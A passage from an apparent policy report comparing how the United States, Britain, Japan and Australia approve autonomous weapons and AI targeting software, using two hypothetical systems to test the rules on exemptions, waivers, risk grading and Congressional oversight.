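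The 2023 version created the Autonomous Weapon Systems Working Group to help the three officials. Its members represent the under secretaries, the general counsel, the chief AI officer, the director of operational testing and several parts of the military's joint staff. They must all be federal employees or serving members of the forces, which excludes contractors. The group helps the officials consider the whole department's interests but approves nothing itself. If a service asks, it also advises whether a weapon needs senior review and what problems the review might raise.

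A service has to submit any weapon that requires approval, but it can conclude that a weapon is exempt without consulting the group. The under secretary for acquisition must make sure that purchasing rules require a written record of that conclusion, before development and again before fielding. The directive does not name anyone outside the programme who has to confirm the conclusion.

### Example A and the exemptions

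The directive excludes some weapons, including cyber weapons, mines, unguided munitions and munitions that an operator steers by hand. It also excludes unarmed vehicles. Other weapons must meet the directive's standards for design, testing and training but do not need senior review. A flow chart reduces these exemptions to four questions, and if the answer to any of them is "yes", the three officials do not need to review the weapon.

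Suppose A is a new design that no earlier senior approval covers. It isn't semi-autonomous, because its operator chooses an area and a type of target but never a particular vehicle. It doesn't defend a base or a crewed ship, aircraft or vehicle against attack, and it doesn't protect uncrewed vehicles. It carries a warhead, so it isn't limited to non-lethal, non-kinetic force, as a jammer is. None of these exemptions applies, so A goes to senior review. If the officials refuse approval, the service may not develop or field it.

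Small changes to the drone or its mission can produce a different answer.

| Change to example A | Senior review? | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| An operator watches and can stop each attack | Yes | Supervision alone does not earn an exemption |
| Supervised, and used only to intercept a sudden or massed drone attack on a staffed base | No | This is local defence against equipment |
| The same defensive drone can also attack people approaching on foot | Yes | The exemption covers only equipment as a target |
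| The same defensive drone flies off to find the trucks that launched the attack | Probably | Hunting launchers goes beyond intercepting an attack on the base |
| An operator selects each radar vehicle, and the drone has no autonomous mode | No | The drone is semi-autonomous |
| An operator usually selects each vehicle, but forces also intend to use an autonomous mode | Yes | A weapon with both modes needs approval |
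| The drone jams radars and carries no warhead | No | The force is non-lethal and non-kinetic, and the target is equipment |

The exemption for bases and crewed platforms exists because an operator may not have time to approve each shot when dozens of missiles or drones arrive at once, and because the target is usually an incoming weapon with nobody in it. Warships have carried automatic guns to shoot down such weapons for decades. The 2023 wording also allows "networked" defence, so the interceptor can sit some distance from the base it protects. But a base with no people in it would not qualify for this exemption.

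The exemption for protecting uncrewed vehicles is looser. An operator must still supervise the weapon and the target must still be equipment, but the exemption is not limited to local defence or to sudden or massed attacks. Suppose a supervised version of A flies ahead of a group of uncrewed aircraft and destroys radars that could guide missiles towards them. A service could argue that it is defending the aircraft and needs no senior review, although the weapon is doing almost exactly what the original A does. The three officials might well reject this argument if they heard about it, but the exemption would let the service proceed without their review.

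The exemption for semi-autonomous weapons depends on how forces intend to use them, so a drone like the Altius can qualify if operators are meant to choose every target. Commanders in the field must then keep to that use, because the directive requires specific approval to use or modify a weapon in ways the exemptions don't cover. That rule gives the senior officials some say over use as well as fielding. It works only if a commander notices that the weapon's use has changed, which is difficult in cases like the swarm that loses sight of its tank formation.

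### Software like example B

Example B, which produces a list of targets for an officer, does not go to senior review because the directive covers only weapon systems and B is software with no weapon attached. Building it into a weapon would not usually change this. A semi-autonomous weapon may identify potential targets, point them out to operators and prioritize selected ones without senior review, provided that an operator still chooses what to attack. B would need senior review only if its list went to the weapons without going through an officer first.

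This boundary is simple to administer, but it depends on the officer making a real choice. An officer counts as the person who selects a target whether they have an hour to examine it or ten seconds. The directive requires weapons to have understandable controls and trained operators, but B is not a weapon, so nobody has to show the three officials that its users have enough time to disagree with it.

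CSIS's *Defining Autonomy*, which appeared after the White House ordered a new version of the directive, argues for moving the boundary so that the whole "kill chain", the software that combines sensor data, selects targets and decides when to strike, counts as a weapon system in its own right. The argument is strongest for software that decides and less clear for B, which only recommends, though Gallego asked Hegseth in his letter how the new version would also prevent friendly fire caused by AI targeting recommendations.

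Allen's objection to sending every retrained model back to senior officials also applies to such software. These officials could still review a product like B once, before its first use, but they are not currently required to.

### Waivers and the objections of Human Rights Watch

In cases of "urgent military need", the vice chairman or any of the three under secretaries may ask the deputy secretary of defense, the Pentagon's second-ranking civilian, to waive the review. The waiver can remove the approvals required at both stages and the checks that officials must make. The directive does not define urgency, limit how long a waiver lasts or cap how many weapons forces may field under it.

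Human Rights Watch, which campaigns for a treaty on autonomous weapons, has objected since the directive's first version to letting top officials waive the policy, and it also objects to the exemptions. The waiver is a weakness because a military is most likely to call its need urgent during a war, when it has the least time to test a weapon and the most opportunities to use it. The official who grants the waiver also belongs to the department that wants the weapon.

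The Pentagon does not seem to have replied to the group directly, but the directive provides part of an answer. A waiver covers only the senior review, so the services must still test the weapon, train its operators and conduct a legal review. The same duties apply to exempt weapons. The 2012 version expressly barred officials from waiving the legal review. The 2023 version omits that prohibition, but the services have a separate duty, which a waiver does not cover, to review every autonomous and semi-autonomous weapon they acquire. A waiver does remove the three officials' check, before fielding, that the legal review is complete.

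There are also reasonable arguments for allowing a waiver. If an enemy introduces a new kind of attack, waiting for complete test results may lead to more deaths than fielding an imperfect defence. The deputy secretary outranks the under secretaries, so a waiver moves responsibility up to one identifiable person.

The exemptions are a more serious problem than the waivers. A service can decide in peacetime, on its own reading of the text, that a weapon is exempt, and it may never have to defend that reading to anyone outside the programme. A waiver, by contrast, requires a request, an emergency and the deputy secretary's approval, and Congress must now be told about it.

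### What changed in 2023, and the missing 2026 update

The 2012 directive had much the same structure, with three approvals before development and three before fielding. The chairman of the Joint Chiefs approved for the military, a task the 2023 version gave to the vice chairman. The under secretary for acquisition, technology and logistics approved at both stages, but the Pentagon has since divided that post between the research and acquisition chiefs.

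In 2023 the Pentagon began requiring more evidence for the review. It added limits on the area of an attack to the existing limits on its duration, and it added checks on risks to non-targets, rapid reprogramming, monitoring after fielding and adherence to the ethical principles for AI.

The 2012 version exempted supervised weapons from review only when they defended manned bases and platforms, and barred them from selecting humans as targets. The newer version lets exempt weapons target only equipment, which is at least as strict, but extends the exemption to networked defence and the protection of uncrewed vehicles. It also drops an explicit rule that required semi-autonomous weapons on unmanned platforms to be designed so that they would not start selecting their own targets after losing contact with their operators. A weapon intended to do this now counts as autonomous and needs review.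 The old rule was broader because it required engineers to prevent the behaviour even if nobody intended it.

Horowitz, who led the rewrite, told Inside Defense and other reporters that it was "not a major policy change". Garamone (2023), writing for the Pentagon's own news service in *DOD Updates Autonomy in Weapons System Directive*, likewise reported that the core of the policy was unchanged and that the department had updated it because technology, the security environment and its own structure had changed. Klare (2023), in *Pentagon Seeks to Facilitate Autonomous Weapons Deployment*, thought the new version seemed designed to ease autonomous weapons into the arsenal. The text partly supports both views, because the officials have more to verify than before, but a service that wants to protect its drones with other drones has a new way to avoid their review.

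A third version of the directive is overdue. The White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026) set a 90-day deadline, which passed on 3 September, and also requires a review of the directive every year. By 8 December no updated text was publicly available, and there was no reliable report that the Pentagon had issued one. The 2023 version was therefore still the latest public one, and nobody outside the government could say whether the next would keep, narrow or remove the senior review.

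In a letter of 12 June, Gallego defended the existing procedure and questioned whether 90 days allowed enough analysis of the risks to American troops and allies. He asked for answers by 26 June on topics including friendly fire, briefings for allies and the staff assigned to prevent civilian harm. Hegseth's office had not replied when NOTUS interviewed Gallego the following week. Horowitz told NOTUS that an update was less worrying than some feared, because the military could be trusted to want reliable weapons. His argument is fair for malfunctions, which endanger the troops who use the weapon, but less reassuring for risks that fall mainly on civilians or on relations with allies.

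### How Congress checks the reviewers

Congress does not approve individual weapons under the directive, but it has added a new requirement for information about the review in each of three successive annual defence acts. The fiscal 2024 act requires the defence secretary to notify the defence committees within 30 days of any change to the directive, describing the change and giving the reasons for it. So if the Pentagon issued the 2026 update without publishing it, the committees should still find out. The fiscal 2025 act requires a yearly report, until the end of 2029, on the approval and deployment of lethal autonomous weapons.

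As a third duty, the *National Defense Authorization Act for Fiscal Year 2026, Section 1061*, as copied in AGORA, an online archive of AI laws, requires the secretary to notify the defence committees in writing within 30 days of each waiver. The notice must describe the weapon or technology, give the reason for the waiver and state how long it should last. It must be unclassified, although the secretary may add a classified annex. The section also adds legal reviews to the subjects the yearly report must cover.

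The notice makes it harder to use waivers routinely and quietly. It must include an expected duration, which gives legislators a date on which to ask whether the emergency is over. The directive itself provides no such date. But the forces could use a weapon for almost a month before anyone in Congress learned of the waiver. The section also gives the committees no power to reverse a waiver, so if they object, they have to use their ordinary powers, such as calling officials to a hearing or cutting off money. The duty to notify does not cover a service's conclusion that a weapon is exempt.

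A deeper limitation is that the review itself exists only in Pentagon policy. Section 1061 applies to "any successor directive", so the Pentagon would still have to report waivers under a new version. But if that version had no senior review, there would be nothing to waive, and the Pentagon could comply with the law without sending any waiver notices. Congress would receive an explanation of the change after it was made.

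In June 2026 the Senate Armed Services Committee proposed to close this gap in its draft of the defence act for fiscal 2027. According to the Arms Control Association's *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules* (2026), the draft would write the existing review process into law, so the Pentagon could no longer abolish it by rewriting its own directive. The text came largely from a bill by two senior Democrats, Jack Reed and Chris Coons, but the committee's Republican majority accepted it into the base text. The committee still largely endorsed autonomous weapons and urged the department to "maximize uses" of the technology.

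The draft also went further than the directive in several places. Weapons would have to let operators supervise them, intervene and end an attack. They would also have to include fail-safe mechanisms for returning to manual control and record the data and logic behind each choice of target. The directive already requires procedures for switching functions off, but it allows officials to approve weapons that nobody supervises after launch. If the final law kept the supervision requirement, A might need a reliable data link to its operator. That would be a substantial change, because one expected advantage of these weapons, according to the Congressional Research Service, is that they can operate where communications have failed.

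Another provision would create a central record of failures, unintended behaviour and near misses. This could help reviewers as much as Congress, because officials considering a new drone could see how similar ones had gone wrong. NOTUS reported that the bill would require the department to report incidents and share details of its safety testing with Congress, and would forbid it from using AI to plan attacks without appropriate human judgement. That last rule could cover software like B, but the bill did not specify what such judgement would involve. A separate provision would prohibit using AI to decide to launch or detonate a nuclear weapon.

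The draft gave the director of operational testing the job of ensuring that weapons work as expected against an enemy who adapts. The Arms Control Association pointed out that the Pentagon's budget request for the same year would have cut that office's funding by two-thirds. Senior officials can demand realistic tests under a directive or a statute, but they still need someone to check the results.

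One drawback of putting the review into law is that Congress would have to act whenever the procedure needed a significant change. The Republican senator Mike Rounds told NOTUS that a policy on this technology can be out of date within six months. A statute could avoid much of this problem by specifying who must approve a weapon and what Congress must be told, while leaving the technical tests to the Pentagon. Horowitz was relaxed about the directive's revision but favoured legislation that would secure people's central role in decisions to use force.

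The proposal was still moving through Congress in December. The House had passed its version of the defence act on 22 July. On 8 December the Senate Armed Services Committee (2026) released a negotiated text that drew on both chambers' bills. The House version, *Michael D. Rogers National Defense Authorization Act for Fiscal Year 2027* (U.S. House of Representatives, 2026), appeared the same day. The headline of Aviation Week's *NDAA Proposal Authorizes $1.15T Top Line, Differences Remain* (2026) suggests the bargaining was not over. The committee's short announcement did not mention autonomous weapons, and provisions often disappear in such negotiations, so its June draft is not a reliable guide to the final act's contents. Until Congress enacts a provision of this kind, the Pentagon can change or end the senior review by revising its directive.

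## Approval levels that rise with risk

The American review applies to certain types of system, so it covers weapons that select their own targets but not software that only recommends them. The British defence ministry's policy is to grade each use of AI by the risk of harm, send the riskiest uses to a top civil servant or a minister, and leave the rest to more junior staff.

Matching the approval level to the risk makes the most sense for target-ranking software like example B, because an assessor who has to estimate consequences cannot dismiss the software for having no warhead. This approach also means senior officials don't have to review routine projects.

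Defence ministries usually refer projects to more senior officials according to cost, but targeting software can be cheap. Under the British rules, a programme may have to go to a central committee or even a minister because of its ethical risk, although its cost alone would not require this.

### Britain's five grades

Joint Service Publication 936 (JSP 936), the UK Ministry of Defence's *Dependable Artificial Intelligence (AI) in Defence* (2024), sets rules for AI in surveillance, autonomous vehicles, personnel work and decision support, but excludes search engines and low-risk office tools. Each project must assess its ethical risks at the start, and again if a change to its scope or outputs alters the overall risk. These risks include physical injury, discrimination, unreliable behaviour, poor security and gaps in human responsibility.

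Each use of AI then gets one overall risk grade, based on how likely harm is and how bad it would be. Critical and severe risks go to the second permanent under secretary, the ministry's second-ranking civil servant, or to ministers "by exception". Major risks go to a body that oversees all of defence, such as the Joint Requirements Oversight Committee or the Investments Approvals Committee. Moderate and minor risks stay with the organisation running the project, such as the Army or the Royal Navy, which can delegate the decision.

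No grade automatically sends a project to a minister. *Laying the Groundwork* (2025), a progress report by the UK Ministry of Defence, says that novel, contentious or higher-risk uses "may" need approval at very senior levels, including by ministers, but JSP 936 does not define this exception. So a weapon with the highest grade could enter service without any elected politician having approved it. One advantage is that a permanent official can build up experience that a minister who soon moves on cannot. But the minister has to answer to Parliament if the weapon goes wrong.

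JSP 936 also singles out AI used for "kinetic effects", meaning physical force, and AI in novel or contentious applications. These projects must go to the ministry's AI policy unit, the Defence AI and Autonomy Unit, if the risk is high enough for the department's leaders to take ownership of it. On the most natural reading, the referral depends on the risk grade, so a missile that uses AI does not go to senior officials merely because it is a missile. The American directive, by contrast, sends certain weapons to senior officials regardless of the assessed risk.

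Each organisation must appoint a Responsible AI Senior Officer, and 17 had done so by October 2025, including the Army and the Oil and Pipeline Agency. These officers make sure that their organisation has suitable procedures, training and ways of passing risks upwards, a role similar to the Chief Responsible AI Officer that the REAIM summit proposed in 2026. They do not test or certify systems, or run them in operations. Their clearest personal decision comes when a system moves between organisations, for example from its developers to the forces that will use it, because the receiving officer must understand and accept the risk.

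JSP 936 describes a goal as much as a working procedure. Its covering note calls it "the aiming point or ideal end state" and allows organisations that cannot yet comply to plan how they will. In its progress report a year later, the ministry described its work as "at a formative stage" and said the biggest problem across its organisations was a shortage of suitably qualified people.

The ministry has also reorganised since it wrote the rules. The UK Ministry of Defence's *AI Ethics Advisory Panel Minutes* (2025) record that in December 2025 officials were still clarifying how the ministry's new parts would work together and were considering how to strengthen the policy on responsible AI. The offices that JSP 936 names may therefore change.

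### Examples A and B under the British rules

Suppose a British team wants to develop example A, the radar-hunting drone. The team would begin with five questions from the second part of JSP 936, which also appear in *The UK's AI Principles*, a training card for such teams. The questions cover what the team is trying to achieve, why it needs AI, who might be affected, where forces will use the system and how it might fail. The team would also have to explain where people exercise control, because British policy calls for "meaningful human control" through human involvement suited to the context. For A, that would mean pointing to the limits that the commander sets before launch.

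The grade depends heavily on a project's safeguards, because assessors grade the residual risk, meaning the risk that remains if the safeguards are in place and work as intended. As an invented example, suppose A would hit a civilian vehicle once in 50 flights over inhabited country, and a geographical limit would cut this to once in 5,000. Assessors would use the second figure. This is reasonable up to a point, because officials ought to judge the system that forces will really use, and teams should get credit for making it safer. But the safeguard that lowers the grade may be the part that most needs a senior official's scrutiny. If the limit relies on satellite navigation that an enemy can jam, a senior official might spot the problem, but a project with a low enough grade never reaches one.

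Over a town, A's risk would probably be rated critical or severe, and the decision would go to the second permanent under secretary. Over a well-enforced exclusion zone at sea, the risk might only be rated major, and a committee would decide. The three American officials would have to review A in both cases.

The British rules continue to apply once A is in service. The team must define the conditions in which A has performed acceptably, and the forces must monitor whether they are still using it in those conditions. If a commander wanted to move A from the sea to a town, the ministry would have to re-examine how people control it and who is responsible. Adding a radar to A's library would require tests of A's old behaviour as well as its new behaviour. If A started attacking the wrong vehicles, the forces would have to withdraw it until someone at the appropriate level had reviewed it. These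 rules do not require a senior official to approve individual flights.

The rules apply to Example B from the start because they expressly cover decision-support tools. In JSP 936, "must" marks a compulsory step and "should" a recommended one. B's makers must label it as AI, and they should identify other sources of information, to show how strongly the ranking may influence the officer. If B supports risky decisions, a specialist should check its output further.

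B's grade is harder to predict than A's because B's main safeguard is the officer, and the grade depends on how far the assessors trust the officer to catch mistakes. If they assume that the officer will reject most bad recommendations, they may judge the residual risk to be moderate, and the Army could approve B by itself. If trials show that tired officers accept nearly everything, the same software could be graded critical.

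At the December 2025 meeting of the UK Ministry of Defence's AI ethics panel, SIPRI researcher Alex Blanchard argued that a false output from such software does harm only if a person believes it and acts on it, according to the minutes. He said efforts to reduce the risk must therefore focus on whether users can challenge, correct or disregard the output. Assessors should therefore not count the officer as a safeguard until they have tested the officer as well as the software. They could plant errors in a trial and count how many the officers catch in the time they would have in combat.

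Panel members also said that tools used well before a targeting decision can have an "invisible" influence on it. Software that sorts surveillance pictures and software that ranks targets might each seem to pose a moderate risk on its own, even though errors in the first pass into the second. JSP 936 tells teams to consider failures that spread between connected systems. But each risk grade still covers a single use, and the published rules do not provide for grading a chain of tools together.

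### Japan, Australia and France

Japan has a simpler scheme, which its defence minister announced in June 2025 (Japan Ministry of Defense, *Press Conference by Defense Minister Nakatani*, 2025). Under the ministry's *Guideline for Responsible AI Application in Research and Development* (2025), officials ask whether the AI's output affects any function with destructive capability. If it does not, the system is low-risk and the project office mainly does its own assessment.

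If it does, a meeting that includes legal experts reviews the concept before the project begins. The ministry cancels the project if the system could not comply with the law, or if it would be a lethal weapon that operates entirely without human involvement. Any system that passes is high-risk. Specialists inside the ministry then review it at milestones such as the start of the project, design approval, and the start of testing and operation, and consult outside experts where necessary.

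A would go to the legal review, which would depend largely on whether choosing an area and a type of target counts as "an appropriate level of human judgment". B might avoid both reviews. The guideline mainly concerns prototype equipment, and a Japanese assessor could reasonably call B low-risk because its ranking affects a weapon only through an officer.

The guideline does not specify the rank of the people who decide, because Japan left the review procedures and institutions to separate rules. It also covers only research and development, while the ministry wants its forces to use far more AI. In September 2026, one official warned that Japan would have difficulty cooperating with the United States if its forces could not keep up, according to Adnkronos' *Japan Defense Ministry Stresses Importance of AI Use* (2026). The ministry called for making the most of AI while keeping people involved.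 That conclusion was due to inform a revision of Japan's main security documents by the end of the year, according to Jiji Press' *Japan Defense Ministry Stresses Importance of AI Use*.

Australia does not set approval levels by risk. The Australian Department of Defence's *Policy Settings for Responsible Use of Artificial Intelligence in Defence* (2026) makes one identifiable official, the Accountable Officer, answerable for each AI capability at each stage of its life, including use. This official must document and accept the system's risks, limitations and controls, and choose a suitable way for people to control it. The department must record every handover between Accountable Officers, and an officer who delegates the work remains accountable for it. This arrangement fits Australia's argument that control can build up over the nine stages of its system.

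Australia's policy requires controls to be in proportion to the likely consequences, but it does not set a level of risk at which a decision goes to a minister or the chief of the defence force. It also does not specify the Accountable Officer's rank, though its examples are capability managers (often the heads of the services), capability sponsors and design authorities. The department describes the policy as implementing the 2023 declaration, so Australia evidently thinks it can satisfy paragraph C by identifying a responsible person for every system without stating how senior that person must be.

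According to the survey of other countries in the Japan Ministry of Defense guideline, France's armed forces ministry opposes developing fully autonomous lethal weapons, and its military ethics committee issued an opinion on autonomy in such weapons in 2021. The survey lists Britain as opposed too. Such a policy rules out some weapons before anyone assesses their risk, but it doesn't establish who approves the rest, and the survey does not specify which rank must do so in France.

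| Country | What sends a decision higher | Who approves | Does it cover use? | What is public |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Britain | The grade for residual ethical risk | Critical or severe: second permanent under secretary, or ministers by exception. Major: a defence-wide committee. Lower: the organisation itself | Yes, through monitoring, reassessment and a duty to halt unacceptable systems | The rules and a progress report, but not the toolkit for assessing risk |
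| Japan | AI output that affects a destructive function | Review meetings, rank not stated | No, only research and development | The guideline and its criteria, with procedures left to separate rules |
| Australia | No fixed trigger | The Accountable Officer for that stage, rank not stated | Yes | The policy |

### When a team grades its own project

The team that wants a system usually knows most about it, so it has to do much of the assessment. British training material tells project teams to start the assessment themselves, and JSP 936 does not reserve the final grade for an independent assessor. A team that reports a severe risk has to persuade the second permanent under secretary to approve the project, while its own organisation can approve one with a moderate risk. Grades could drift downwards even if everyone is honest, because a team that has spent years designing safeguards is likely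 to believe they work.

Outsiders cannot tell how much room for judgement the method leaves, because the toolkit for assessing ethical risk is in the second part of JSP 936. That part is not available to the public, according to *Supporting Resources*, a page on the same training website. The public documents are also slightly inconsistent. *The UK's AI Principles* lists four grades, omitting "severe". JSP 936 uses "medium or high risk" to describe the projects that managers should report to their Responsible AI Senior Officer, although neither word is one of its grades.

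That duty to inform is one of the safeguards against a wrong grade, but it applies only once a team has acknowledged a substantial risk. Another is a recommendation that large projects, and those with significant ethical risk, have an ethics manager and an independent check on their ethics work. The ethics manager may also hold another job if competent and independent enough. A small project whose team has wrongly graded its risk as minor could miss both safeguards.

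Each organisation's executive board must also send the second permanent under secretary a yearly assurance statement, with evidence that an auditor could examine. In principle, this extends scrutiny to minor tools, because someone could pull a tool's file and ask how it got its grade. In its public summary of the statements, the ministry concluded that governance matched the level of AI activity, but it based this on what the organisations reported about themselves. The summary does not give the number of projects at each grade or the number that went to the top level for approval, and it includes no example of a reviewer raising a grade.

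Better records would make such checks easier. The Defence AI Centre, which gives the ministry technical guidance, has published a handbook for people who build and test military AI. The lawyer Tom Whittaker writes in *AI and Defence* that the handbook sets out what evidence teams need and how they should raise concerns with programme managers and Responsible AI Senior Officers. It also has templates for recording a model's purpose, performance and limitations. Its material on law, ethics and governance was still in development when Whittaker wrote.

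The ethics panel gives the department outside advice but does not approve systems. Its members include academics, people from industry and the head of Article 36, an organisation that campaigns on weapons. They have reviewed draft policies and real cases. The panel met in February 2025 and not again until December, when members asked for more frequent meetings.

The *MOD AI Ethics Advisory Panel minutes* (2024) show that Paul Lincoln, then the UK Ministry of Defence's second permanent under secretary, chaired the panel in September 2024. This gave members direct access to the person who approves the riskiest systems, but that person also ran the meeting where they might have questioned those approvals. The chief scientific adviser stood in as chair for the December 2025 meeting, and the ministry had yet to confirm a permanent one.

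Parliament has less access than the panel. In 2023 a House of Lords committee on AI in weapon systems argued that Parliament should be central to decisions about developing and using autonomous weapons. Under JSP 936, senior leaders review the risks and keep evidence of their decisions, which is meant to reassure ministers and, through them, Parliament. Legislators therefore depend on the department's own account of its grading.

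Urgency could weaken these safeguards. According to the training card, urgent military needs may call for "an amended approach to risk handling and ownership", but it does not specify who can authorise one. Senior leaders are also pressing for speed. According to the UK Ministry of Defence's *Putting Artificial Intelligence (AI) at the heart of UK Defence* (2026), the defence secretary and the ministry's leadership wrote to staff in June 2026 about the need to adopt AI faster than Britain's adversaries. Some of the signatories may also have to tell a project team to stop.

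Outside critics took up the subject that autumn. Cole and Wilkinson (2026), in *The United Kingdom’s Military AI Ambitions Need Guardrails*, noted that a new government had committed further to its ambitions for AI. Overton (2026), in *Britain's military AI revolution*, written for the campaign group Action on Armed Violence, criticised secrecy, reliance on private contractors and weak safeguards. The toolkit remains unpublished, which makes the complaint about secrecy hard to dismiss.

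Japan has a similar problem. The Japan Times called objectivity a key challenge because ministry officials do the screening, and added that the guideline's effectiveness depends on how much data companies disclose. But a Japanese team would find it harder to argue for a lower category, because whether an AI's output affects a destructive function is largely a question of fact, while the British grade rests on estimates of likelihood and impact. However, the Japanese test may miss B.

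Britain could reduce the problem without giving up its grades. It could require someone outside the project to grade any system that selects or recommends targets, and it could regrade a random sample of the systems that teams have marked moderate or minor. Without the sample, a grade that is too low may come to light only after an accident. The Responsible AI Senior Officers could coordinate this work between organisations, so that the Navy checked the Army's grades, although the shortage of qualified people would limit how many files they could examine.

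## Relying on commanders: United States policy since 2025

The Trump administration has kept the senior review of autonomous weapons so far, but it holds that an accountable chain of command already provides oversight of military AI. Every weapon in service is under a commander, who answers to higher commanders and ultimately to the defense secretary and an elected president. On this view, extra boards and approvals delay equipment that troops need without making anyone more responsible.

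Donald Trump made this case in National Security Presidential Memorandum 11, which the White House issued on 5 June 2026. He blamed earlier administrations for "undue bureaucracy" that slowed the adoption of AI, and accused rivals of using autonomous technology with little regard for human oversight. Pete Hegseth, the defense secretary, drew a similar lesson from Ukraine in a speech that September. *U.S. creates new Autonomous Warfare Command* (Vincent, 2026) quotes him as saying that no single type of drone wins wars and that forces need a system that "maximizes the ability to adapt". If an enemy changes its jamming every few weeks, a drone that takes months to approve in Washington may be useless when it arrives.

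The argument is strongest for decisions about particular attacks, because a commander in the theatre knows far more about them than an under secretary does. It is weaker for flaws that arise in development, which a commander may be unable to detect. By law, the chain of command runs from the president through the defense secretary to the combatant commanders, who lead operations. It excludes the under secretaries and the vice chairman, who conduct the senior review. If the Pentagon relied on the chain alone, it would lose the officials best placed to refuse a weapon that commanders want.

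### The four pillars of Memorandum 11

The memorandum covers the armed forces, the intelligence agencies and other bodies with a national security role. Trump organised it around four "pillars": adoption, adaptation, assurance and accountability.

Under the adoption pillar, agencies must remove unnecessary barriers to rapid deployment and give their staff the most advanced models without delay. Adaptation means fitting commercial or open-source products to military needs and building AI in-house only where a commercial product would be unsuitable.

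The assurance pillar contains most of the safety requirements. Agencies must test the AI they adopt and ensure it is reliable, robust, steerable and controllable. They must also ensure that no company or adversary can disable, degrade or materially modify a system troops depend on without the government's knowledge and approval.

Under Memorandum 11, a system is controllable if people can monitor its operation and results and can "take corrective action as needed". The definition does not specify who monitors the system, how quickly they must correct it, or whether anyone must be able to stop an attack in progress. The drone in example A hunts radar vehicles without further approval. If its unit reviewed the results of each flight and corrected the drone's radar library before the next one, an official could call the drone controllable even though nobody could recall it after launch. A stricter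 official could require a data link so that the unit could recall it.

The memorandum defines the chain of command as the "properly designated succession of individuals" who exercise authority, direction and control "to accomplish a lawful objective". The word "individuals" implies that software cannot be part of the chain. The definition does not reserve any decision for a particular rank.

The memorandum's wording on accountability is narrow. Under the memorandum, commanders, directors and agency heads "shall remain responsible and accountable" for ensuring that "these obligations" are met, and the obligations listed just before concern censorship, ideological bias, unlawful surveillance, and Americans' civil liberties and privacy. Read literally, the provision does not cover a drone that hits the wrong vehicle abroad. Commanders already answer for such attacks under military law, but the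 memorandum does not add a duty to answer for a faulty weapon. The accompanying White House fact sheet, *President Donald J. Trump Signs Historic Directive on AI* (2026), describes accountability more broadly, as a chain from the American people through the president to the warfighter.

### Which of the 2024 approvals survive

Memorandum 11 replaced National Security Memorandum 25 and its "associated guidance". The Biden administration had issued the earlier memorandum in October 2024 (White House, 2024). It ordered every agency that used AI in national security systems to have a chief AI officer and a governance board of senior leaders. A companion document, the White House's *Framework to Advance AI Governance and Risk Management in National Security* (2024), set out the details. Memorandum 11 does not name the framework, but "associated guidance" almost certainly includes it, because officials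 wrote the framework to carry out the Biden memorandum.

The framework's main safeguards applied to "high-impact" AI, whose output is a principal basis for a decision that could create significant risks to safety, national security, international norms or rights. Before using such a system, an agency had to assess its risks, test it in realistic conditions and, where practicable, have it evaluated by someone who had not helped to develop it. The agency also needed a process for seeking senior leaders' approval of uses that carried significant risks or could damage American foreign policy. The framework did not specify which leaders.

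The framework left weapons to Directive 3000.09, so repealing the framework does not affect the senior review of A. The repeal matters more for B, the software that ranks targets for an officer. B is outside the directive, but it would probably have counted as high-impact under the framework, because the officer relies on its ranking to decide what to strike. If B also estimated civilian casualties, the framework would have prohibited that use without rigorous testing and supervision by trained staff. On paper, the 2024 framework therefore filled one of the directive's largest gaps.

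| Policy in 2024 | Position under Memorandum 11 |
|---|---|
| Process for senior leaders to approve high-impact uses with significant risks | No equivalent |
| Chief AI officer and governance board in each agency | Not required, though other laws and policies may keep them |
| Only the chief AI officer may waive a safeguard, for up to a year at a time, and must tell the department head and the national security adviser within three days | No equivalent |
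| Yearly public count of waivers | No equivalent |
| Evaluation by someone outside the development team, where practicable | Testing required, but not by an independent evaluator |
| A person "in the loop" for actions critical to the president's nuclear decisions | No equivalent |
| Senior review of autonomous weapons under Directive 3000.09 | Continues until the Pentagon changes the directive |

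Some of these approvals could return. Trump gave the White House budget office and an interagency committee 90 days to write a new governance policy for national security AI that is consistent, where appropriate, with the rules for other government AI. The budget office issued those rules in April 2025, and they still provide for chief AI officers, governance boards and extra safeguards for high-impact uses. If the new policy copied them, B might again need approval from outside its own programme.

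The 2024 framework also had little time to produce results. Agencies had 180 days, until April 2025, to adopt its safeguards for high-impact AI, and Trump returned to office three months before that deadline. Its supporters therefore cannot cite a long record of senior leaders stopping dangerous systems.

### Fewer guardrails, or different ones

Civil liberties groups objected to the change at once. EPIC's *White House Publishes National Security Presidential Memorandum, Removing Guardrails on AI* (2026) called the memorandum's assurances about constitutional rights "lip service". Small Wars Journal's *Speed Over Caution* (2026) described a decisive shift in priority from cautious governance to fast adoption.

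Other readers thought the memorandum was more careful than its rhetoric suggested. Rocco's *White House National Security AI Memorandum Takes Meaningful Steps* welcomed the updated military policies and the plans to recruit technical experts. In *What Trump’s National Security AI Memo Gets Right—and Leaves Unresolved*, written for the Council on Foreign Relations, Michael Horowitz, who led the 2023 rewrite of Directive 3000.09 under Biden, found "more continuity than change" and noted that experts from both parties had long wanted a human chain of command to be accountable for AI. In the same article, Vinh Nguyen, formerly the National Security Agency's chief responsible AI officer, argued that the administration treats speed and safeguards as joint requirements.

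Nguyen's analysis supports the view that the new policy is stricter in some respects. Under Biden, companies volunteered their most advanced models for testing by a civilian standards body. The Trump administration wants to make assurance a condition of the contract and build its own means of testing, including a dedicated test range. The assurance pillar also applies to all the AI that agencies adopt, whereas the 2024 safeguards were mandatory mainly for high-impact uses. Suppliers may therefore have to prove more than before, although the officials who accept their products need fewer approvals.

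That trade could work for defects that tests can find. It is less suited to questions of judgement, such as whether B's officers have enough time to disagree with its ranking or whether a small gain in speed justifies the risk to civilians. A test can measure how often officers reject bad recommendations, but someone still has to decide what rate is acceptable.

Horowitz also doubted that people would trust this White House to carry out the policy. A system that relies on human accountability works only if those who enforce it respect institutional checks, and Horowitz argued that the administration had spent 18 months acting as if executive power had no constraints. The memorandum gives no one outside the executive branch a new way to check compliance, so the administration does not answer this objection by calling civil liberties and constitutional protections "non-negotiable" in its fact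 sheet.

### "Any lawful use" and the dispute with Anthropic

The administration had already set out its approach to suppliers in January 2026, when Hegseth issued the *Artificial Intelligence Strategy for the Department of War* (the administration's name for the Department of Defense). Hegseth called for an "AI-first" force and argued that moving too slowly was riskier than fielding imperfect systems. The strategy set up a board that could waive internal requirements not set by statute. It also gave purchasing officials 180 days to add standard "any lawful use" language to the department's AI contracts, so that suppliers could not forbid lawful uses.

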